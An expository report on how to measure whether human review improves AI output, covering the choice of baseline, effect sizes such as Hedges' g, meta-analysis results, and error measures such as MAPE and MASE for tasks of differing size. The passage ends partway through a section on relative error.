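# Measuring how much human review improves AI output when tasks differ in size and difficulty

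## What human review is and what its marginal value means

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it, and may accept, edit or replace it. Newspapers and hospitals do this every day, and regulators count on it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calls human review "a load-bearing premise of contemporary AI governance" and cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and detect anomalies. If review does not improve the output, much of the protection these rules are meant to provide is missing.

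Human review may well not improve AI output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. A reviewer can also damage work that was fine. Organisations therefore have to measure the effect. The natural measure is the marginal value of review, which is the quality of the work after review minus its quality before, on the same tasks. This is simple to define for one task, but surprisingly easy to get wrong over many.

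### A workflow from draft to use

Jan Stian Vold, development editor at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, estimates that its reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. An AI model writes a short version of the finished story, the reporter checks it, and then an editor does. Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or because it misses what the reporter considers the main point. This account comes from *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026). Trattner's research centre takes funding from the newspaper and its owner.

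"AI alone" is the draft before any person changes it, and "reviewed output" is the text after the editor has finished with it. When a reporter accepts a draft untouched, the two are identical, though the review still took time. "AI alone" includes any automatic checks. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a second model screens the first model's suggested headlines and search terms before any journalist sees them, and in October 2026 it rejected about one attempt in six across the newsrooms that share the system. If a study used the first model's raw attempts as "AI alone", repairs made by software would be counted as the journalists' work.

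Elsewhere people throw most drafts away. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. When a doctor discards a draft and writes a new reply, the new reply is the reviewed output. But the system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that got no response. Drafts for those unanswered messages have no reviewed output to score.

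### Checking finished work and working alongside an AI

People often cite studies as evidence about human review when those studies measured something else. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* sorts the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) by when the person steps in. A user can steer the agent beforehand by setting its task and permissions, monitor it while it works, or audit the result afterwards. In this report, review takes place after the AI has finished and before anyone uses the result.

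The timing of review matters because a check at the end cannot alter the draft. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for deployment that saves each finished run once and replays it under many review rules. Replay fails when a person can interrupt the agent midway, because the correction changes what the agent does next, and the evaluator must run or simulate the job again. An interrupted run also leaves no untouched draft to compare with, so the evaluator has to measure the AI's unaided performance in a separate run.

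Other studies measure how much AI improves human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether cases meet the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against a party who has not responded. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (6.0% in relative terms) and over 25% faster. The 5.3 points are the AI's contribution to the reviewers' accuracy. A court deciding whether it still needs the reviewers would want to know how much they improve on the AI working alone.

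### Loss, and the value of review on one task

To subtract, we need a number for how bad an output is, which decision theorists call a loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as L(Y, d), where Y is the true state of the world and d is the decision. For a numerical estimate, the loss might be the distance from the truth or the square of that distance. For a diagnosis, it might have one value for a missed disease and another for a false alarm.

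Let yᵢ be the truth on task i, aᵢ the output of AI alone and rᵢ the reviewed output. The marginal value of review on that task is

mᵢ = L(yᵢ, aᵢ) − L(yᵢ, rᵢ).

Review helped if mᵢ is positive and did harm if it is negative. The net value of review is mᵢ minus the time reviewers spent, which can be calculated only after their minutes and the output's errors are converted to the same units.

Whether review appears to help can depend on the choice of loss. Suppose an AI misses by 4 on each of two tasks, and a reviewer corrects the first perfectly but increases the second miss to 7. Total absolute error falls from 8 to 7, so review helped by that measure. But total squared error rises from 32 to 49, so review hurt by that measure, because squaring gives large misses more weight. A loss can also leave out whole classes of mistake. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes,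 points out that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to catch, because nothing on the page is wrong. A loss that counts only false statements would leave them out too.

Amin and colleagues use the phrase "marginal value" for the reverse quantity, what AI information adds to a person. If the expected loss is 20 for a person alone, 12 for the AI alone and 10 for both together, adding the AI to the person reduces the loss by 10, but adding the person to the AI reduces it by only 2. An employer deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs the second figure. Their definition also assumes that the person makes the best possible use of the AI's information, so the value can't be negative. Real people fall short of that, for instance by counting the same evidence twice when the AI's advice rests on facts they already knew, so the measured value of real review can be negative.

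Bergens Tidende estimates that about one in ten summaries needs a fix. The reporter spends between a few seconds and a couple of minutes checking each summary, and the editor spends another minute or two. Suppose the loss is 1 for a summary that needs a fix and 0 for one that does not, and assume, generously, that the reporter and editor fix every bad summary and spoil none. Review then lowers the average loss from 0.1 to 0, so its marginal value is 0.1 per summary. The newspaper spends very roughly 10 to 40 minutes of checking for every summary it fixes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a clumsy sentence matters to its readers.

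Many organisations record how often the reviewer agreed with the AI, which is easier to record than loss. In Utah, Doctronic's AI system handles prescription renewal requests, and in the first phase of the pilot a licensed practitioner must authorise every one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report monthly how often physicians and its system agree. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, though it notes that the sample was small. TechTarget reported that the AI escalated the other 28% to a physician.

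So physicians overruled a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases (9% of 72%). Review improved six or seven cases in a hundred if they were right every time, but made no net improvement if they were right half the time and the mistakes they corrected were as serious as the ones they introduced. The agreement rate is the same either way. According to the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic has also graded its disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades are a step towards measuring the loss from each error, but someone still has to establish who was right.

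Clinical notes written by speech recognition are a clearer example. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference of 55.8 percentage points is a marginal value as defined above, because both figures measure the same kind of output against a standard of correctness, before and after review.

### Reviewing everything and reviewing one more

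Averaging mᵢ over all outputs gives the value of reviewing everything, but managers setting a review budget usually need the value of reviewing one more output, which this average does not give.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer fixes every wrong output without spoiling any right ones. Reviewing all 100 has an average value of 0.10 corrected outputs per review. If 8 of the 10 errors are among the 20 outputs with the lowest AI-reported confidence, reviewing those 20 has an average value of 0.40. The other 80 contain only 2 errors, so after the first 20 reviews, the expected value of the next one is 0.025, a quarter of the overall average.

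Chatrath and colleagues have a formula for the reliability of such a mixed system:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of outputs that go out unreviewed, a the success rate among those, and h the success rate among the outputs that people review. In the example c is 0.8, a is 78/80 and h is 1, so R is 0.98, against 0.90 with no review and 1.00 with full review. The first fifth of the work buys four fifths of the improvement. How an organisation should choose that fifth is a problem of its own. Chatrath and colleagues also warn that h may change with the choice, because the cases a rule sends to people may be harder than the rest.

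Utah's pilot will move from full review to partial review. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to pharmacies, then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients retrospectively, then review 5–10% a month. The average benefit of review in the first phase would not show what the state loses by skipping a particular check later. Retrospective review is useful for revealing errors, but it cannot improve a prescription that has already gone out, so the patient has received the output of AI alone.

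### Size and difficulty

All of this assumes that losses on different tasks can go into one average. Two kinds of difference between tasks get in the way.

One way tasks differ is in size. An error of 5 is large when the true quantity is 10 and trivial when it is 10,000. For example, an AI might make ten estimates. On nine of them, the true quantity is about 10, the AI alone is off by 5, and review cuts the error to 1. On the tenth, the true quantity is 10,000, the AI alone is off by 400, and review raises the error to 440.

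| | Error of AI alone | Error of reviewed output | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine small tasks | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| One large task | 400 | 440 | −40 |
| Average of all ten | 44.5 | 44.9 | −0.4 |

Review removed 80% of the error on nine tasks and added 10% to the error on one large task, yet the average error rose. The large task accounted for about 90% of the total error before review, so it determined the result almost by itself. That is appropriate if the errors are in dollars and the question is how many dollars were lost in total. If the question is whether reviewers generally improve estimates, the large task should not dominate, so researchers use scale-free measures, which have no units.

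Tasks also differ in difficulty. An AI may be right 95% of the time on one sort of task and 30% on another. Review can add at most 5 percentage points to the first and 70 to the second, while careless review can lower accuracy by up to 95 points on the first and 30 on the second. Raising accuracy from 95% to 98% removes 60% of the errors, whereas raising it from 30% to 50% removes only 29%, even though the gain in points is much larger. The same organisation can have both sorts of task. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, the owner of Bergens Tidende, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common", speaking of AI-generated content in general, while Vold reported almost none in summaries of a text given to the AI. A figure that pools easy and hard tasks depends heavily on how many of each the sample contains.

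### Some statistical vocabulary

The *arithmetic mean* of the ten gains in the table (nine of 4, one of −40) is their ordinary average, −0.4. The *median* is the middle value when the gains are sorted, here 4, so using the median instead of the mean changes the apparent effect of review from harmful to helpful. The *geometric mean* multiplies n positive numbers and takes the nth root of the product. It suits ratios. If review halves the error on one task and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, but their geometric mean is 1, because the two changes cancel out proportionally.

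The *standard deviation* is roughly the typical distance of the values from their mean. For the ten gains it is 13.9, much larger than the mean. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true average in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The textbook method gives about −10.4 to 9.6 here. This range is only a rough guide because one task is so unlike the rest, but it shows that ten such tasks are too few to tell whether review helps on average.

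In a *randomised trial*, researchers choose at random which outputs go to a reviewer, or which people get to use the AI. Without random assignment, reviewers may receive the hardest cases, and reviewed work can then look worse than unreviewed work even if every review improved it. With enough tasks, random assignment tends to make the groups similar in difficulty.

Anyone measuring the marginal value of review then has to decide, more or less in this order:

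1. what to compare reviewed output with: AI alone, a person alone, or the better of the two;
2. how to scale errors on tasks of different size, and which average to take, a problem familiar to people who revise computer forecasts;
3. how to combine scores and pass rates from easy and hard tasks;
4. whether to count the errors that reviewers correct separately from the correct answers they spoil;
5. whether to score the same output before and after review, or to run a randomised trial;
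6. which outputs to review, and how to charge for the reviewers' time.

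## What reviewed work is compared with

Researchers who study people working with AI compare the joint result with one of three baselines: a human alone, AI alone, or the better of the two. The same experiment can count as a success against one baseline and a failure against another, so "people with AI did better" means little unless the baseline is named.

### Three baselines

Let H be the average score of a human alone, A the average score of AI alone, and R the average score of the two together. If the human checks and corrects the AI's work, R is the average score of the reviewed output. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when R exceeds H, "AI augmentation" when R exceeds A, and "human-AI synergy" when R exceeds both.

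The right baseline depends on the decision. An employer deciding whether to give AI to staff who work unaided needs R − H. R − H is also sensible where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. An employer deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs R − A, the marginal value of review, because only this figure isolates what the reviewers add. Someone designing a process from scratch, who can use people, AI or both, needs R minus the larger of H and A.

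Vaccaro and colleagues describe three experiments whose conclusions depend on the baseline. Cabrera, Perer and Hong showed participants an AI's answer to each case and let them make the final decision, once with hotel reviews that might be fake and once with images of birds. Lai and colleagues let people edit an AI system's summaries of posts, which is review in the strict sense.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together | Gain over human alone | Gain over AI alone | Gain over the better |
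|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |
| Summarising posts (out of 7) | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

With the hotel reviews, a researcher who measured only the human baseline would report a 14-point gain, even though human involvement made the AI's answers 4 points worse. In contrast, editing improved the AI summaries, raising their quality from 4.7 to 5.5. Vaccaro and colleagues still count that experiment as a failure of synergy, correctly by their definition, because people who wrote their own summaries scored 5.8. But an organisation with many AI summaries and no time to write new ones would benefit from the 0.8-point improvement.

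R − max(H, A) equals R − A when the AI performs better, and is lower than R − A by H − A when the human does. A negative R − max(H, A) is therefore evidence of harm from review only if the AI performed better than the human.

### Hedges' g

Some experiments measure accuracy, while others measure time taken or essay grades. To pool the results, researchers convert each difference into standard deviations, usually with a measure called Hedges' g. If a group of 20 people averages 75 points with AI, a comparison group of 20 averages 70, and each group's standard deviation is 10, the difference is 0.5 standard deviations. Hedges' g is slightly lower, about 0.49, because it corrects for small samples.

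1. Subtract the means: 75 − 70 = 5.
2. Pool the standard deviations s₁ and s₂ of the two groups, of sizes n₁ and n₂: s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]. Here s = 10.
3. Divide the difference by s: 5/10 = 0.5. This figure is Cohen's d.
4. Multiply by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9), because d runs slightly high in small samples. Here the factor is 0.98, so g = 0.49.

If lower scores are better, as with error counts or minutes taken, the sign of the effect size flips. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

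The division in step 3 is a problem because it makes g depend on the standard deviation as well as on the improvement. If the standard deviation were 25 instead of 10, the same 5-point gain would give a g of 0.2, a small effect instead of a medium one. A 10-point gain would give 0.4, so g can rank an improvement below another that is half as large.

The standard deviation depends on things that have little to do with the benefit of review. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate it across participants, scoring each person by their average over the cases they handled. A mixed group therefore produces a smaller g than a uniform group of professionals with the same gain. Giving some participants easy tasks and others hard ones also spreads out the scores.

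The number of cases also affects g. Some experiments in the 2024 analysis used as many as 500 images and others as few as 15. Suppose people's true accuracy varies around 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance increases the standard deviation of their observed scores to about 12 points over 15 cases, but only to about 5.4 over 500. A 5-point gain then gives a g of about 0.4 with 15 cases and 0.9 with 500, even though the people and the AI are the same.

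In comparisons with AI alone, a fixed set of AI answers gets the same score for every participant if they all handle the same cases, so the AI's score has no spread across participants. With groups of equal size, this shrinks the pooled standard deviation in the formula above by about 30% and inflates g by about 40%.

Vaccaro and colleagues' first manuscript used a "ratio of means", R divided by the better of H and A, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the published file of referees' comments and replies. One referee praised the ratio, another advised them to play it down, and they switched to "the more common Hedges' g". In the example above, the ratio is 75/70, or 1.07, however scattered the scores are. That is an advantage, but the ratio changes if one counts mistakes instead of right answers. If the scores are percentages correct, accuracy rose by 7% while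 errors fell from 30 to 25, or by 17%. Papers should print the raw means so that readers can work out whichever measure they prefer.

### Two meta-analyses

The 2024 meta-analysis pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well a human alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. This resembles review, though someone who gets advice while deciding is not quite checking finished work.

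In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents found the papers, judged which were eligible and extracted the numbers. It covers only generative AI, whereas the earlier experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. It includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

| People with AI compared with | 2024: g (95% confidence interval) | 2026: g (95% confidence interval) |
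|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| AI alone | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | not reported |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The bottom row matters most for the value of review but has had the least attention, with the 2024 figure reported in the supplement. That figure, 0.30, suggests that people improved on the AI's work, but its interval just includes zero.

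That average also combines two opposite results. In the 249 effect sizes where the AI alone did better than the human alone, adding a person made the result worse than AI alone by 0.53. In the 121 where the human did better, adding a person improved on AI alone by 2.20. This improvement is unsurprising, since a competent person can ignore a bad AI answer and give their own.

The overall figure therefore depends on how often researchers happened to test an AI that beat their participants. If the two groups are weighted by their share of the effect sizes, which roughly approximates the statistical model, the average turns negative once the AI is the better performer in more than about 80% of cases. That share was 67% in the 2024 sample. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so the 0.30 may no longer hold.

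The benefit of adding people to AI also varied with the kind of task. Compared with AI alone, the average effect was 1.07 for creating something, such as a text or an image, and 0.22 for choosing an answer or giving a number. The first figure rests on only 34 effect sizes, and the second has an interval that includes zero. Among 315 effect sizes for decisions scored by accuracy, people with AI beat AI alone in 52% and beat the better of people alone and AI alone in 44%.

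Results differed far more between experiments than chance would explain. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between effect sizes that does not come from sampling error. In 2024 it was 93.8% for the comparison with humans alone, 99.3% for AI alone and 97.7% for the better of the two. In 2026 it was 92.9% against humans alone and 93.8% against the better of the two. For the 2024 comparison with AI alone, the Vaccaro and colleagues supplement gives the variance of the underlying effects as 4.25, a standard deviation of about 2.1 around an average of 0.30. With so much spread, a hospital or newspaper can learn almost nothing about its own reviewers from the average.

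The newer analysis has a bigger gap in its data. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come with a score for AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't be used to measure what the person added to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues list the comparison with AI alone as a secondary outcome, but their paper gives no figure for it. That figure is probably higher than −0.35, because the −0.35 comes from a harder standard, the better of human alone and AI alone. How much higher depends on how often the human did better than the AI. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the −0.35 to −0.20.

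The paper also warns that the 54 experiments may differ systematically from the rest, that both analyses leave out unpublished work, and that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make them equally useful. In both analyses, smaller experiments showed larger gains over humans alone. This pattern often appears when disappointing small studies go unpublished, so 0.64 and 0.53 may both be too high. The AI agents could also have misread papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. That agent found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose extracted data it checked.

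A referee of the 2024 paper raised a more basic objection in comments that Nature Human Behaviour published. The referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, which barely affect average performance. An error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system. The authors agreed that this was important and suggested that researchers build measures that weight errors by their expected harm. Until experiments do that, a negative g for average accuracy can't settle whether to remove a reviewer whose job is to prevent rare disasters.

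Few organisations run even the simple comparison. Vaccaro says in an MIT Sloan article that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

### Picking the better of two noisy scores

The "better of the two" baseline tends to be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues choose whichever of the human or the AI scored higher on average in the experiment, then use that same score as the baseline. Even if a human and an AI are equally good, one of them will usually score higher by chance, and the baseline will include that luck.

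The size of the bias is easy to derive. The larger of two numbers a and b equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

Let a and b be the measured means of two performers with the same true mean, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard error s (the typical distance of a measured mean from the true one). On average (a + b)/2 is correct, so the whole bias comes from the second term. The difference a − b has a standard deviation of s√2. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So |a − b| averages 2s/√π, about 1.13s, and half of that is

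s/√π ≈ 0.56s.

For example, suppose the human and the AI are each right 70% of the time, and s is 3 percentage points. The baseline will average 71.7%. Reviewed output with a true accuracy of 71% is better than either, but on average it will appear 0.7 points worse than the baseline.

In units of g, the bias is about 0.56/√n, where n is the number of participants per condition. It is 0.13 with 20 participants and 0.06 with 100. The bias shrinks quickly as the gap between the two performers grows, to about 0.20s if their true means differ by s and 0.05s if they differ by 2s. It is also smaller, about 0.40s, if only the human's score is noisy.

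The bias probably doesn't explain most of the −0.23 or the −0.35, because in many of these experiments the human's and the AI's scores were far apart. It matters more in a small experiment with an evenly matched pair, where it can make a modest gain look like a loss. Sorting experiments by whether the human or the AI scored higher introduces the same bias. An AI that got lucky is more likely to land in the "AI better" group, so the −0.53 there probably overstates the harm people did. Neither meta-analysis describes a correction for this bias.

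Researchers can avoid the bias by naming the stronger performer before the experiment, or by using half of the tasks to identify it and the other half to make the comparison. The bias does not affect measurements of the value of review, because their baseline is AI alone, whether or not it is the stronger performer.

### Better models, unchanged grades

In an experiment with 13 AI models, the baselines changed differently as AI improved. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly gave each access to one of the models or to none. The tasks included writing a memo on the results of a website test, choosing a steel supplier and planning a response to a viral complaint about a skin cream. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 for a grade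 of 5 or higher.

For the tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also collected responses from 11 models working alone and had them graded with the same rubric.

| | Weaker models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Human with AI | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Human alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gain over human alone | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Gain over AI alone | 0.6 to 1.0 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

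The best models averaged above 6 on their own. People scored about 0.8 of a grade higher with AI than without it, whichever model they used. But compared with AI alone, people raised the weak models' work by as much as a full grade and lowered the strong models' work by as much as 1.7 grades. This difference would not show up in a study without an AI-alone condition.

AI-alone grades rose by 0.51 for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, while grades for people with AI changed by −0.03 (standard error 0.155). The two slopes differ by about two and a half standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The details are less certain because Merali had only 109 AI-alone responses, about ten per model, and compute accounts for just 9% of the variation in their grades. The averages above 6 also belong to the top scorers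 among 11 models, and picking the highest of 11 noisy averages overstates the top model's performance more than picking the higher of two does.

Merali concludes that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and that they lower anything much better towards their own level. That may be right, but the experiment did not test review. Participants were given a task and a chat model to use, not the model's finished answer to check. The 4.3 is therefore a grade for working with an AI, and several other things could have kept it flat.

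Some participants may hardly have used the model. The average rating participants gave their use of it was 3.59 out of 5. Anyone who wrote most of the memo themselves never had the AI's answer, so they did not make it worse. Others may have asked for help with only parts of the memo, or left out some of the instructions, and so got worse material than the model produced when given the whole task.

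Pay could also have mattered, because a grade of 2 was enough for the basic $15 and finishing sooner raised a participant's earnings per minute. Completion time on these tasks fell by about 10.7% for each year of model progress. People with better models may have chosen to finish early instead of polishing their work. If so, they gave up some quality to save time, and an employer might be happy with that trade.

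The result also depends on how model progress is measured. When Merali used the models' release dates instead of their compute, grades on the same tasks rose by about 0.38 per year. But that calculation includes people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, so some of the rise comes from having any AI at all. Merali does not report the trend by release date for AI users only.

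It is also unclear whether Merali planned the comparison with AI alone. In May 2025 Merali registered a study of white-collar tasks with a similar design. The public entry lists time, earnings and grades as outcomes and does not mention grading work done by the models alone, but the full analysis plan is not public.

The plateau does not appear in every study. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, an earlier paper with the same main title, reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in model compute raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations, so people can pass on at least some of a better model's quality. The higher grades don't show whether the translators improved on the models' own translations.

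## Error measures for tasks of different size

An evaluator who uses AI alone as the baseline still has to combine the errors on many tasks into one number. When the tasks differ in size, whether review appears to help can depend on how the evaluator combines them.

Suppose an AI system estimates three quantities and a reviewer revises all three estimates.

| True value | Error of AI alone | Error of reviewed output | AI error, % of true value | Reviewed error, % of true value | Relative error |
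|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 40% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |

The reviewer improved the two larger estimates and made the smallest one worse. The common measures give these results:

| Measure | AI alone | Reviewed output | Review appears to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 74 | 54.7 | help |
| Root mean squared error | 116 | 86.8 | help |
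| MAPE (mean percentage error) | 20% | 21.7% | harm |
| MdAPE (median percentage error) | 20% | 15% | help |
| Total error divided by total true value | 20% | 14.8% | help |
| Arithmetic mean of relative errors | 1 | 1.08 | harm |
| Median of relative errors | 1 | 0.75 | help |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 1 | 0.91 | help |

The reviewer cut the error by a quarter or raised it by 8%, depending on the measure. In the formulas below, n is the number of tasks, yᵢ is the true value on task i, and eᵢ is the absolute error of the output being scored (the size of the miss, ignoring its direction).

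### Absolute error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average miss, in the units of the task:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ eᵢ.

As in the earlier ten-task example, the largest task accounts for most of the error before review, 200 of the 222 units. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, depends even more on this task, which contributes 99% of the squared error before review.

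*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of error measures, gives retail sales as a case where averaging raw errors is appropriate, because the scales are meaningful and a business may care most about its biggest products. But it makes no sense to add an error in euros to an error in patients, and converting one task from euros to yen would change its weight in the average.

MAE also favours the median. When the true value is uncertain, the median of the possible values has the lowest expected absolute error, while the mean has the lowest expected squared error. According to *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*, the two estimates coincide only if the distribution is symmetric. Suppose a spare part sells 0 units in six months out of ten and 10 units in the other four. Always forecasting 0 gives an MAE of 4, while forecasting the mean, 4, gives an MAE of 4.8.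 A reviewer who changed every forecast from 4 to 0 would therefore improve the MAE, but a company that followed those forecasts would never stock the part. The same change would raise the mean squared error from 24 to 40.

### Percentage error

Dividing each miss by the true value removes the units:

pᵢ = 100 × eᵢ / yᵢ.

MAPE is the mean of the absolute percentage errors, and MdAPE is their median. Managers find percentages easy to understand, and MAPE is popular. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors.

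MAPE rises in the three-task example because the 2 extra units of error on the smallest task add 20 percentage points, while the 50 units saved on the largest subtract 5. The same miss counts for more as the true value approaches zero. A miss of 4 is an error of 40% if the true value is 10 and 400% if it is 1. If the true value is 0, the percentage is undefined, so the evaluator has to drop the task. This loses information, because an AI that predicts demand for something nobody buys has made a mistake worth counting.

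Evaluators often discard the most extreme percentage errors before averaging. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object that the cut-off is subjective and that trimming a lopsided distribution biases its mean. MdAPE needs no trimming, but it doesn't depend on how large the errors above the middle one are. If the reviewer had missed the smallest quantity by 4,000 instead of 4, MdAPE would still be 15%.

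Percentage errors also favour low answers. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. The best estimate is 30, the median, under absolute loss, but about 22 under MAPE.

The lower figure is best because a miss of a given size counts five times as much when the true value is 10 as when it is 50. Gneiting shows that the best answer under percentage error is the median after weighting each possible value y by 1/y. For values spread evenly from 10 to 50, this weighted median is √(10 × 50), or 22.4. A reviewer who lowered every estimate from 30 to 22 would cut the expected MAPE from 44% to 38% but raise the average miss from 10 to 11.6.

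The same weighting affects how upward and downward revisions score. Suppose the AI's estimate is 30, the reviewer raises it to 40, and the truth is equally likely to be 20 or 50. If the truth is 50, the revision reduces the miss by 10, which is 20% of the true value. If it is 20, the revision increases the miss by 10, which is 50% of the true value. The average miss stays at 15, but MAPE goes up by 15 percentage points. If the AI had said 40 and the reviewer 30, MAPE would have gone down by 15 points. Davydenko and Fildes therefore consider MAPE unfit for comparing upward with downward corrections.

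The "symmetric" MAPE, or sMAPE, is an attempt to treat high and low answers alike by dividing by the average of the true value and the estimate ŷᵢ:

sMAPE = (1/n) × Σ 200 × eᵢ / (|yᵢ| + |ŷᵢ|).

sMAPE gives a larger error for an underestimate than for an overestimate that misses by the same amount. If the truth is 100, an estimate of 50 has an error of 67% and an estimate of 150 an error of 40%. In the three-task example, sMAPE rises after review from 18.2% to 18.9% if the AI and the reviewer both overestimated every quantity. With misses of the same size, it falls from 22.2% to 18.9% if the AI's estimates were all too low and the reviewer's all too high.

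The formula for symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) varies between papers. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* describes a version without the factor of 100 and finds mistakes about sMAPE throughout the literature. An evaluator who uses sMAPE should state the formula.

### Scaled error

Percentage errors cause trouble because each one divides by a single true value, which may be tiny. The average of many values is a steadier divisor. If a product has sold 100 units a month on average, a miss of 20 counts as 0.2 even in a month when it sold only 1. Forecasters call this the MAD/mean ratio (MAD is mean absolute deviation, here the same as MAE). It assumes the average is stable. If sales have grown tenfold, the historical average is far too small and recent misses look huge.

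Some evaluators divide total error by total true value across all tasks. In the three-task example, this ratio falls from 20% to 14.8%. The largest task still dominates the result, even though the ratio looks scale-free. Both percentages have the same denominator, 1,110, so the relative improvement is exactly the same as for MAE.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by how hard the quantity is to predict. For each series of past values, the evaluator computes how far off a naive forecast would have been, where the naive forecast says that each period will equal the one before:

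sᵢ = average of |this period's value − last period's value| over the history of series i,

MASE = (1/n) × Σ eᵢ / sᵢ.

A MASE of 0.5 means the forecast's errors are on average half the size of the naive forecast's past errors. For monthly data with a yearly cycle, the evaluator can use the value from the same month a year earlier as the naive forecast.

Hyndman and Koehler tested the older measures on three ordinary series, including the stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Zeros and repeated values produced infinite or undefined results, and sMAPE could be negative. Of the scale-free measures they compared, only MASE worked on all three series, and they recommended it as the standard.

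MASE weights each task according to its history. If the naive forecast's typical errors on the three tasks are 5, 40 and 250, review lowers MASE from 0.57 to 0.55, a slight improvement. If the smallest quantity has been steadier, so that its typical error is 2 instead of 5, the same review of the same AI output raises MASE from 0.77 to 0.95.

A nearly constant history makes sᵢ close to zero, so the scaled error becomes very large. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of measurements from running software, reports this problem with flat series. The scaled error also makes long-range estimates look bad, because it compares them with a naive forecast that predicts only one step ahead. The remedy in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* is to make the naive forecast predict equally far ahead, though the paper warns that this complicates the measure.

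Many reviewed tasks, such as estimating the cost of a particular lawsuit, have no series of past values. An evaluator could instead use the error of a simple rule, such as quoting the average cost of similar past cases, as long as they settle on the rule before anyone sees the results.

### Relative error

An evaluator of human review already has a natural yardstick for the difficulty of each task, namely the AI's own error. The relative error is

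ρᵢ = eᵢ of reviewed output / eᵢ of AI alone.

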